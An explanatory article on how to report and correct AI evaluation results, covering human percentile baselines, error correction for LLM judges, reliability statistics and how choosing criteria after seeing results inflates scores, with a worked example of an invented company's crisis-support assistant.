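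Small errors in grading would change the percentiles a lot, because many candidates have similar scores. Martínez calculates that if GPT-4's essays deserved nine fewer points, they would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-timers to the 24th.

In 50 new runs, GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 75.7% in the original study. The score varied with the prompt. With a bare request to answer the question, GPT-4 got 70.9% right, which puts it at the 64th percentile of first-time test-takers. With sample questions and worked answers in the prompt, it got 79.5% right and reached the 87th percentile.

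GPT-4's pass was much more certain than its percentile rank. It scored 28 points above 270, the usual pass mark used by licensing bodies, so its essay score would have had to drop from 140 to below 112 for it to fail. Martínez accepts that an error of that size is unlikely. By percentile, the same performance ranked anywhere from above most candidates to slightly below the average new lawyer.

### What to state with a percentile

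A report that gives a percentile should also state who was in the comparison group, how many people it included, what conditions they worked under, and who scored their answers. The conditions include time limits, internet access and any reason to try hard. Bar candidates, for example, gain little from scoring far above the pass mark, so their scores may understate what they could do.

If the invented company compares its assistant with crisis-line volunteers, it could write: "The assistant's replies met the rubric on 77% of messages. The 80th percentile of 40 volunteers from two helplines was 71%. Volunteers had ten minutes per message and could use their handbook. The same judge marked all replies without being shown who wrote them." The company would also need clinicians to check the judge's marks on the volunteers' replies, because the judge could favour machine-written text even when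 the source is hidden. A judge that is five points harsher on people than on models would lower the volunteers' 80th percentile and make the assistant look better than it is.

The Astra card covers the first two items well. It gives the number of experts for three of its four human baselines and describes their qualifications, such as PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience. It doesn't state the experts' time limits, whether they could look things up or who graded their written answers. OpenAI let models browse the web on ProtocolQA, with some sites blocked, so if the experts worked from memory, part of any difference between their scores and the models' is due to web access.

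Human baselines also become less useful as models overtake them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model, Astra's predecessor, scored higher than every human expert on each of four knowledge tests. Such a result depends heavily on the number of experts. A model truly at the 90th percentile of experts has a 28% chance of outscoring all of 12 randomly chosen experts, but only a 2% chance of outscoring all of 36. And once every new model outscores every expert, the comparison can't show which model is more dangerous. OpenAI is considering retiring TroubleshootingBench and the tacit-knowledge test because models may have reached the top of their useful range. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from the end of October, still included TroubleshootingBench. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separated the evaluations it uses to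 assess High and Critical capabilities from others that are only "informational".

"Critical" is the level above High, at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without people. The marks for this level in the Astra card are not percentiles of human scores:

| What the model has to predict | Mark | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Which altered virus shells will assemble (rank correlation) | 0.600 | 0.528 |
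| How mutations affect a human protein (R², the share of variation explained) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which animals' cells (composite score) | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations will arise in an evolving virus (error, so lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Few people could predict such measurements unaided, so a human percentile would mean little. OpenAI consulted internal and external experts on the first mark. It set the other three using internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the last mark it also used the results of a simple statistical prediction. OpenAI says these three marks were difficult to set and calls its approach preliminary.

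A mark based on 14 experts' opinions is open to the same doubts as one based on twelve test takers' scores, and OpenAI reports only the final marks. If most of the experts proposed an R² between 0.55 and 0.65 for the protein test, Astra's 0.40 is well below the mark. But if their answers ranged from 0.30 to 0.90, some of them proposed a mark that Astra has already passed. Publishing the individual answers would show which is the case and would take no extra work.

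## Working out whether a pass is real when the scoring has errors

The invented company now runs its judge on 1,000 replies from the new model. The judge marks 800 of them MET, a score of 80% against a pass mark of 75%. A different 1,000 replies would have given a slightly different score, but the 95% interval for that variation is only about 77.5% to 82.5%, so the model seems to have passed comfortably.

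That interval is calculated as if every mark were correct. On the validation set, the judge accepted 160 of the 170 replies that raters accepted (94.1%), but it also accepted 16 of the 30 that they rejected (53.3%), and a judge that accepts so many bad replies can give a mediocre model a score of 80%.

### Single items and averages

How much a judge's errors matter depends on whether each reply has to pass or only the average does. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 100 of 1,000 replies and wrongly rejects another 100. The errors cancel out, so the average is exactly right, and a company can still use it to decide whether to release a model. But if the company uses the judge to check each reply before a user sees it, all 200 errors are wrong decisions.

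A judge that scores most individual replies correctly can still raise a failing average above the pass mark if its errors are mostly lenient.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges. Let θ be the share of replies that raters would mark MET, q₁ the share of good replies that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of bad replies that it rejects. The judge's score p is then made up of good replies rightly accepted and bad replies wrongly accepted:

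p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.80 + 0.467 − 1) / (0.467 + 0.941 − 1) = 0.65

So raters would probably have marked about 65% of the replies MET, well below the pass mark. In that case, the judge would accept 615 of the 654 good replies and 185 of the 346 bad ones, which adds up to the 800 it accepted. If this estimate is right, 23% of the replies the judge accepted are bad. The figure was only 9% on the validation set because fewer of its replies were bad.

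The corrected score is much less certain than the raw one. Its variance is

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where n is the 1,000 new replies, m₀ is the 30 validation replies that raters rejected and m₁ is the 170 that they accepted. The 95% interval runs from roughly 48% to 83%. (Lee and colleagues recommend a small-sample adjustment, which gives 47% to 81%.) The pass mark is inside the interval, so the verdict changes from a comfortable pass to undecided.

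About 77% of that variance comes from the middle term, because the company has estimated how often its judge catches bad replies from only 30 of them. Labelling more such replies is the remedy. The table assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same as the number grows:

| Validation replies that raters rejected | 95% interval for the corrected score |
|---|---|
| 30 | 48% to 83% |
| 100 | 54% to 77% |
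| 300 | 56% to 75% |

At the current rate of 15%, the company would have to label about 1,800 more replies to find another 270 bad ones. Clinicians can't label only the replies the judge rejected, because the judge would then appear to catch every bad reply. The company can look for bad replies where they are common, such as in older models' output or in responses to difficult messages, if it believes the judge makes the same errors there. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between bad and good replies. Under that rule, the company's 200 labels would cover about 85 bad replies and 115 good ones, which would narrow the interval from 17 points either side to 13.

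Even if the judge's error rates were known exactly, the corrected score would still be uncertain by about six points either way. The judge accepts good replies only 41 percentage points more often than bad ones, so the correction divides by 0.41, which makes the sampling error almost two and a half times as large.

### One kappa, two verdicts

The judge wrongly accepted 16 validation replies and wrongly rejected 10. Its kappa was 0.44, and the corrected score was 65%, which is below the pass mark. If those two error counts were swapped, kappa would be the same, but the corrected score would be 78%, which is above the pass mark. Kappa therefore can't show whether judge errors raised the score above the pass mark.

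High agreement coefficients don't prevent false findings. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between groups of equal quality, using biased judges. A standard test should find a difference in 5% of such comparisons. With MET/UNMET marks and a kappa of 0.81, it found one in about 37%. With five-point ratings, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that a judge with little random error agrees closely with people, but having so little random error also makes any steady bias easier to mistake for a real difference.

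Arawjo also gives an example with real data, in which six judges scored 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English. Trained raters had found no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47). The judges' average score agreed with the raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, but their raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). The judges had overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points and underrated essays about distance learning by 0.06. A correction based on 30 human-scored essays per topic raised the p-value to 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different draws of those essays, 5% of the tests wrongly found a difference, which is the expected rate.

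### Do the error rates carry over to a new model?

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge's error rates on good replies and on bad replies are the same for the new model as for the validation set, though the share of bad replies may differ. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that the judge and its prompt do not change, but they accept that it can fail if the length or style of the replies affects the judge.

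The company's verdict depends heavily on the assumption that the judge accepts 53% of the new model's bad replies. If the rate is below about 38%, the corrected score is above 75% and the model passes. If the rate is 70%, the corrected score is 41%. Newer models may well fail in subtler ways that the judge misses more often, and judges can accept bad replies more often from some model families than from others.

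Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a borrowed correction can go wrong. Two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known answers, so Fiedler could check every estimate. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of its lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 (points) | 95% interval |
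|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores ranked the wrong model first, and the shared correction made the error much worse while appearing to rule out the truth with confidence. This happened because the correction divides any mismatch between the models' error rates by Youden's J, which is q₀ + q₁ − 1, so a small J turns a modest mismatch into a huge error. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which means that the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

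Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between the values. A large difference is a clear warning against using a shared correction, but the correction can still mislead when the difference is small. On maths questions, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points when it was actually ahead by 0.3.

Corrections may not carry over between domains either. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) tested 448 transfers of a correction between domains, across eight judges. It proves that the change in a judge's accuracy from one domain to another isn't enough to tell whether the correction still works. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends a separate correction for each domain and metric, and keeps human review for safety, where judges and people differed most.

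### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* in 2023. It corrects the judge's average without estimating the judge's two error rates. Researchers label a random sample of the items the judge scores, measure how far the judge's average on that sample is above or below the average of their labels, and subtract the difference from the judge's overall average. On the company's validation set, the judge marked 88% MET and raters marked 85%, so the judge's average was three points too high. Subtracting that from the judge's 80% gives 77%, with an interval of about 71% to 83%.

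A refined version, PPI++, lets the data decide how much weight to give the judge. As Fiedler shows, all these methods can be written in the same form:

corrected score = raters' share on labelled items + λ × (judge's share on new items − judge's share on labelled items)

The judge's share fell from 88% on the validation set to 80% on the new replies, and λ determines how large a real fall this represents.

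| Method | λ | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' marks only | 0 | 85% |
| PPI++ | About 0.4 | 82% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 77% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.45 | 65% |

The same data therefore give anything from a clear pass to a clear fail, and the right choice depends on where the 200 labelled replies came from. They evidently came from a different mix than the new model's replies, in which case the eight-point fall is real, because a random sample of the new model's replies would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. If they were such a sample, the fall would be mostly chance and a λ below 1 would be right. The judge's score moves by only 41% of any real change, so a real fall of eight points on its scale means about 20 points on the raters' scale. The company can't use the 77% or the 82%, and the 65% holds only if the judge's error rates carried over to the new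 model's replies.

When the sampling condition holds, prediction-powered inference is the better method. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. For MET/UNMET marks, PPI++ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. With a very poor judge, λ falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the one given by the human marks alone.

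The company can meet the condition by asking clinicians to mark 200 replies drawn at random from the new 1,000. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human marks this is worth once the judge's marks are added:

effective labels = L / (1 − ρ²(1 − L/N))

L is the number of labelled items, N is the total number of items and ρ is the correlation between judge and raters. The company's judge has a ρ of 0.45, so 200 labels are worth about 240. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. This judge's ρ² is about 0.2, right at the lower limit. Even so, 200 labels from the right model would be more useful for this decision than 1,800 from the old mix. If the corrected score from the new sample came out at 65% again, its interval would be about 59% to 71%, and the company could conclude that the model had failed.

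Arawjo also advises labelling ideally at least 30 items per condition, and never fewer than 15. The judge's prompt should be adjusted only on items outside the labelled sample, because adjusting it on the labelled items would make the correction too small. The correction applies no matter how good the agreement looks.

### Converting the pass mark instead of the score

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, leave the judge's score alone and convert the pass mark to the judge's scale. A model that raters would score at exactly 75% would get

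0.75 × 0.941 + 0.25 × 0.533 = 0.84

from the company's judge. The real pass mark on the judge's scale is therefore 84%, and a score of 80% falls short of it.

The test then adds a safety margin for random variation in the new replies and in the estimated error rates. To keep the risk of passing a model that should fail at about 5%, the company would need a judge score of nearly 89%. By the same calculation, a score below 79% would be good evidence of failure. The model's 80% is just above that, so the result is undecided but leans towards a fail.

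Like Rogan-Gladen, this test requires the error rates to carry over. Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when a judge makes the test more powerful than human marks alone, and the company's judge doesn't meet it. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they checked on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, would have made a corrected estimate more precise than using the same human labels directly. GPT-4.1-mini did improve precision on an easier benchmark. By their formula, a judge that errs equally often on good and bad items must be right at least 85% of the time before it can help.

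### Reliability statistics that need no human labels

All of these corrections need human labels, but some statistics need only the judge's own marks. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested three of these statistics on answers whose correct marks were known.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten points, and each answer contained a random selection of them. A missing point was usually replaced by a sentence on the same subject that made a different claim, so that a judge couldn't rely on topic or length alone. Having built the answers, Zhu knew the correct mark for every point. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each point was present. Its output was unusable for 30 answers. On the other 180, it got 4.72% of the marks wrong, nearly always by accepting a missing point. It accepted 10.4%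 of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present.

The first statistic, *KR-20*, dates from 1937 and measures whether the items on a test rank people consistently. For a checklist of K points it is

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp_j(1 − p_j)/s²)

where p_j is the share of answers marked as containing point j and s² is the variance of the total scores. If answers that contain one point tend to contain the others, totals spread out and KR-20 rises.

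KR-20 was 0.52 for both the judge's marks and the correct marks, which contain no errors. Treating KR-20 as a measure of the scorer's reliability would therefore make a perfect scorer look mediocre. Zhu points out that the match is partly luck. Scattered errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered within answers and questions, which raised it again.

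Zhu then simulated answers with different spreads of quality:

| Chance that an answer contains a given point | KR-20, no judge errors | KR-20, 4.72% errors | KR-20, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every answer | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| From 30% to 70%, depending on the answer | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| From 10% to 90%, depending on the answer | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

At the same error rate, the judge's KR-20 rises from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers become more varied. A judge with 20% errors on varied answers has a higher KR-20 than one with 4.72% errors on similar answers. Zhu makes the same objection to Choi and colleagues, who required a reliability of at least 0.70 in their tests of reworded prompts. Their reliability measure also depends on how much the scored items vary.

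The other two statistics take a pass mark into account, so readers can easily mistake them for the chance of a correct verdict. The *dependability index* compares squared distances from the pass mark:

Φ(λ) = average of (long-run score − λ)² / average of (observed score − λ)²

Here λ is the pass mark, not the weight in the previous formula. Suppose every answer has a long-run score of 7, the pass mark is 5 and the scoring error has a standard deviation of 2. The index is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.50. But an error changes a verdict only if it lowers the score by more than two points, so 84% of verdicts are right if errors follow a bell curve.

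*Livingston-Lewis accuracy* estimates the probability that an answer's verdict matches the one it would get if it were scored on every point the checklist could have contained. It treats the ten actual points as a sample of these. This is useful to an exam board that writes new questions every year, but the company wants to know whether the judge applied the existing checklist correctly.

Zhu's results show both mismatches. An error-free scorer is right 100% of the time by definition:

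| Points needed to pass | Judge's verdicts that were right | Index, judge | Index, error-free scorer | Livingston-Lewis, judge | Livingston-Lewis, error-free scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

At a pass mark of 4 or 5, both statistics rate the judge above a scorer that never errs.

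The study used one judge, and the scored answers repeated the checklist sentences word for word, so real rubrics would probably produce more errors. The answers also came from only 13 questions, so the error rates are imprecise. These limitations don't weaken the case against the statistics, because the error-free scorer's low figures don't depend on the judge. The 30 unusable outputs matter more for estimating accuracy. Counting them as wrong verdicts lowers accuracy at a pass mark of 5 from 0.93 to 0.80.

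Zhu suggests reporting each coefficient next to its value for the correct marks and describing how varied the items are. Reports should also give the judge's error rates for each checklist line. In this study, five of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those five would be a good start.

### Which figure answers which question

The first five rows below follow Zhu's advice, and the last covers the company's case, in which an average has to pass.

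| Question | Figure that answers it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the judge reach the right verdict on a single item? | Share of verdicts that match the raters' | Human marks |
| Is the judge too lenient or too strict, and on what? | False-accept and false-reject rates for each criterion | Human marks |
| Would different instructions have changed the marks? | Variation in scores across several wordings of the prompt | Several wordings; three give only a rough figure |
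| Do the criteria rank items consistently? | KR-20 | The judge's marks |
| Would an item still pass on a different set of similar criteria? | Livingston-Lewis accuracy | The judge's marks |
| What share of the tested model's replies would raters accept? | Corrected average with its interval | Human marks, preferably on that model's replies |

### When a result is too close to the mark

The company should report that its judge scored the model at 80%, that the corrected score is about 65% with an interval of 48% to 83%, and that the verdict is undecided. A few rules help with results like this:

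1. **Allow three verdicts.** The model passes if the whole corrected interval is above the mark and fails if the whole interval is below it. Anything else is undecided.
2. **Let the cost of a mistake settle what happens meanwhile.** An undecided assistant for distressed users should stay unreleased. When crossing the mark means danger, as in OpenAI's biology tests, the cautious course is to act as if the model had crossed it.
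3. **Choose the correction for its assumptions.** The four methods above gave the company scores from 65% to 85%, so picking the most convenient would be easy. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when the judge's error rates look bad, instead of looking for a method that gives a better answer.
4. **Label a random sample of the tested model's own replies.** The company should fix the size of the sample first, because adding a few labels at a time until the interval clears the mark makes a lucky pass more likely.
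5. **Send close single items to a person.** If a reply needs five points out of ten, a lenient judge's 5s and 6s are the verdicts most likely to be wrong.

More labels can't settle every case. If raters would accept 74% of a model's replies, the company would need about 7,400 human labels to get an interval of plus or minus one percentage point, and a model that close to the pass mark barely differs from one that passes. The company would do better to stop labelling, keep the model unreleased and have the clinicians find out what is wrong with the other 26%.

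## How criteria chosen after the results inflate scores

Suppose the judge marks 710 of the new model's 1,000 replies MET. The model scores 71%, four points below the pass mark. The company can no longer change the replies, but it can still change almost everything else that determines whether the model passes.

| Choice still open | A late change that helps | What a reader can look for |
|---|---|---|
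| Statistic | Report F1 (0.92) instead of kappa (0.44) from the same table | The confusion matrix |
| Judge | Switch to a more lenient one | Scores from every judge the company tried |
| Judge's prompt | Reword it until more replies pass | The number of versions, and the items used to choose between them |
| Items kept | Drop some replies as faulty or ambiguous | Whether the number scored matches the number collected |
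| Refusals and ties | Leave them out or count them on the helpful side | The score under each treatment |
| Comparison group | Use a weaker one, such as bar candidates who mostly failed last time | Who was in the group |
| Pass mark | Lower it to 70% | A dated record of the original mark |
| Run or model version | Report the best one | The number tried and their average |

With just two defensible options for each of these eight choices, the company has 256 ways to analyse the same replies.

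Changing the judge may be enough to inflate scores. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, used DeepSeek as its main judge and then rescored everything with Claude Sonnet 5. The two judges agreed with a human rater almost equally often (91.4% and 90.0%), but Claude's scores were 4 to 15 points higher. The study's significant comparisons between models came out the same way under both judges, but a verdict against a fixed pass mark could easily have changed.

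### Honest inflation and deliberate selection

An engineer at the company reads some of the failures to find out why the score is so low. A software fault had cut off 30 replies mid-sentence, and the judge had marked them all UNMET. The engineer removes them, which raises the score to 710 out of 970, or 73.2%. The judge also returned unusable output for another 25 replies, and the software counted those as UNMET. Without them, the score is 710 out of 945, or 75.1%, and the model passes.

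Nobody cheated, and a careful reviewer might approve both exclusions. But nobody would have looked for faults if the first score had been 76%, and nobody checked the 710 accepted replies for them. People search harder for errors when a result disappoints them, so they mostly correct the errors that lowered the score.

Selection is deliberate when someone runs several analyses, knows that they disagree, and publishes the favourable one. Intent matters when assigning blame, but the published figure can be equally wrong without it, and readers usually can't tell whether the selection was deliberate. Honest researchers may not notice that they made a choice. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rigor in AI* that many choices behind a claim stay unstated because they are customary in the field.

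### The best of ten runs

The effect of reporting the best run is easy to calculate. Suppose a model's true score is 70, the standard error of one run is 2 and the pass mark is 73. To pass, a run has to be lucky by 1.5 standard errors, which happens about 7% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten independent runs passes is

1 − 0.933^10 = 0.50

The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If a model's runs have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2, the best of ten therefore averages 70 + 1.54 × 2, or 73.1. When only the best run is reported, a model that should fail has an even chance of passing, and its average reported score is above the pass mark.

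Real runs are rarely independent. If all ten use the same test messages, an unusually easy set of messages raises every score together, and picking the best run gains nothing from luck that all the runs share. Correlation between runs therefore softens the effect:

| Correlation between runs | Chance that the best of ten passes | Average score of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73.1 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 72.2 |
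| 0.9 | 15% | 71.0 |
| 1 | 7% | 70.0 |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, the model is about twice as likely to pass as it would be with a single run. The simplest check is to rerun the test on fresh messages. The luck doesn't carry over, so the new score will average 70.

Some versions of a model really are better than others, so the gain from choosing the best scorer is only partly luck. If the true scores of ten versions also vary around 70 with a standard deviation of 2, the best observed score averages 74.4 and the true score of that version averages 72.2, so half of the apparent gain is real. The main dispute over the best-known AI leaderboard came to be about how much of such a gain is real.

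### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type in a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. Although the scores come from people instead of a judge model, selecting after seeing the results inflates them in the same way.

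In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers tested many unreleased versions under anonymous names and could choose to publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

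To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the effect, but their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

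In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators correctly objected that the simulated gain depends on how widely the researchers chose to spread the simulated scores, and that the difference between the two identical copies could be chance because their confidence intervals overlap. The second point doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the best of many scores is exploiting chance differences. The intervals extend about 21 points either side, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 22 points too high on average.

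LMArena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that it fades as new votes arrive. New votes do dilute the lucky ones, so roughly half of the inflation is gone once a model has as many new votes as it had during testing. A score in a research paper isn't corrected this way, because nobody keeps adding data to it.

LMArena also argues that helping developers find their best model is useful, and that any substantial gain has to come from a better model. Part of the gain is real, as in the ten-version example above. But a rival that submits only one version can't pick a better model or a luckier score from several, and the public doesn't see the scores of the versions that weren't chosen. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first responses skipped this point.

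The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say only a few favoured developers knew about private testing. LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit as many versions as the site could handle. Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year. LMArena promised that when a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

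The version on a leaderboard may also differ from the one people can use. Meta's Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, reached second place in April 2025, but users found it worse than some models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this was probably because Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". Readers can check for this by comparing the exact names of the tested and released versions.

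### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

Researchers also use language models to label texts, for example marking sentences in party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, and then run statistics on the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. They call this *LLM hacking*.

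The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 language models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once on the human labels and once on the labels from each combination of model and prompt. A conclusion from a model's labels counted as wrong if only one of the two sets, model or human, showed a significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

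The risk of a wrong conclusion was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. These figures average two kinds of error. GPT-4o's labels, for example, produced a false difference for 26% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none, and missed or reversed 36% of the differences that human labels did show. These are the risks for an honest researcher who picks one reasonable setup without trying to get a particular answer.

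For a dishonest researcher, the question is whether any setup gives the answer they want:

| Desired false result | Share of hypotheses where some setup gives it |
|---|---|
| A difference that doesn't exist | 94.4% |
| No difference, although one exists | 98.1% |
| A difference in the wrong direction | 68.3% |

These rates are high partly because 18 models with at least five prompts each give a researcher at least 90 chances to find a false difference. With only the seven best models, a researcher could still produce one for 69.7% of the hypotheses that had no true difference. Each of those models produced a false difference about 27% of the time, so if their 35 or more setups had erred independently, a researcher could have found one almost every time. The setups share many of their errors, and this correlation again lowers the rate, but 69.7% is still far too high.

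Accurate labels reduce the risk but don't remove it. In one task, labels with an F1 of 0.96 still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Errors were most common when a result was close to the usual significance threshold (p = 0.05), where the risk of a false difference approached 70%. Some of these errors may be due to the human labels, since a slightly different sample of texts could also have moved the human result across the threshold. The models are also old, and newer ones probably label more accurately. But accuracy is only weakly linked to correct conclusions, so the problem may remain.

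Using more machine labels doesn't reduce false findings. When Baumann and colleagues used only 100 human labels, they found a false difference for about 10% of the hypotheses where there was no real one. When they mixed human and machine labels without a statistical correction, the share was 30% to 40%.

### Which model a paper tests

Papers can also misstate what AI can do by testing an old or weak model and drawing conclusions about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited this practice in a preregistered study, *Frontier Lag*. They searched 112,303 records of papers published from 2022 to early 2026 and found 18,574 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

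The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, and the gap grew by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores about eight points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class. Only 21.2% of papers on models with an optional reasoning mode stated anywhere in the full text whether the mode was on.

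The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Most papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The audit doesn't show that anyone chose a weak model to get a particular result. Slow publication and the cost of the best models could explain much of the gap. Readers can check the exact model, its settings and the test date before accepting a claim that "AI" can or can't do something.

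The researchers also had to make some late choices in the audit itself, which they list. The plan required two human coders to agree at 0.80 or better on which model each paper mainly tested, and required the researchers to stop and fix the coding rules if agreement was lower. Agreement was 0.681, but the researchers didn't stop because an earlier calculation had given 0.896. They also merged twelve task categories into ten after finding that agreement on the twelve was 0.692, below the required 0.75. Merging categories usually raises agreement, because disagreements between the merged categories no longer count.

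A language model directed by one of the two coders settled their disagreements. The audit's estimate was 52.5%, but it would have been 50.2% with only one coder's labels and 58.6% with only the other's. Readers can judge how much these departures matter only because Gringras and Salahshoor published both the plan and the changes.

### Inflated agreement figures

Late choices can also make the judge look better than it is, most commonly when its prompt is tuned on the same items that supply the agreement figure. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used 540 labelled items to improve the prompt with DeepSeek as the judge, and kept another 108 aside. DeepSeek's weighted kappa was 0.555 on the tuning items but only 0.350 on the others. Kimi, a judge from another company, scored 0.712 and 0.711 on the two sets with the same prompt. The prompt had apparently adapted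 to DeepSeek's mistakes on the tuning items. An agreement figure is more trustworthy when it comes from held-back items, and a paper that describes several rounds of prompt changes but only one set of labels warrants suspicion.

Dropping contested items has a similar effect. The company's judge agreed with raters on 174 of 200 replies, or 87%. Suppose the raters disagreed among themselves on 40 of the 200, and the judge matched their majority on 24 of those. If the company drops the 40 as "ambiguous", agreement rises to 150 out of 160, or 94%. There can be good reasons to drop such items. Baumann and colleagues did so because they needed human labels they could treat as correct, and the remaining labels had an average alpha of 0.91. But that figure covers only the texts that people found easy, and a judge will also have to score the difficult ones. Readers can spot dropped items when the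 agreement table includes fewer items than were rated.

Dropping a rater can also raise agreement. *ProactBench* (2026) excluded one crowd worker under a quality rule set in advance, which raised kappa from 0.48 to 0.50. The paper reports both figures, so readers can see that the exclusion made little difference.

Many validations rely on a single rater, often one of the researchers. That person knows what the researchers hope to find and may have written both the rubric and the judge's prompt, so the prompt may reflect one person's reading of the rubric. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, one author supplied all the human labels, but did so without seeing the judges' verdicts. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) reports 96% agreement and a kappa of 0.94 from a hand check of 272 items against the judge's recorded verdicts. Independent marking would probably have given lower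 figures.

The choice of rater can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 82.4% of claims and with another on 94.1%. The annotators labelled different claims, which may explain part of the gap, but a paper that used only the second annotator would have reported much higher agreement. Readers should check how many people marked each item, whether they had a stake in the result and whether they could see the judge's marks.

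When researchers act as raters, they can show whether this affected the results. Four of the five raters in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) were authors, and the paper reports that the fifth agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with one another. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used its first author, three volunteers and two language models as raters, and reports the judge's agreement with each group separately.

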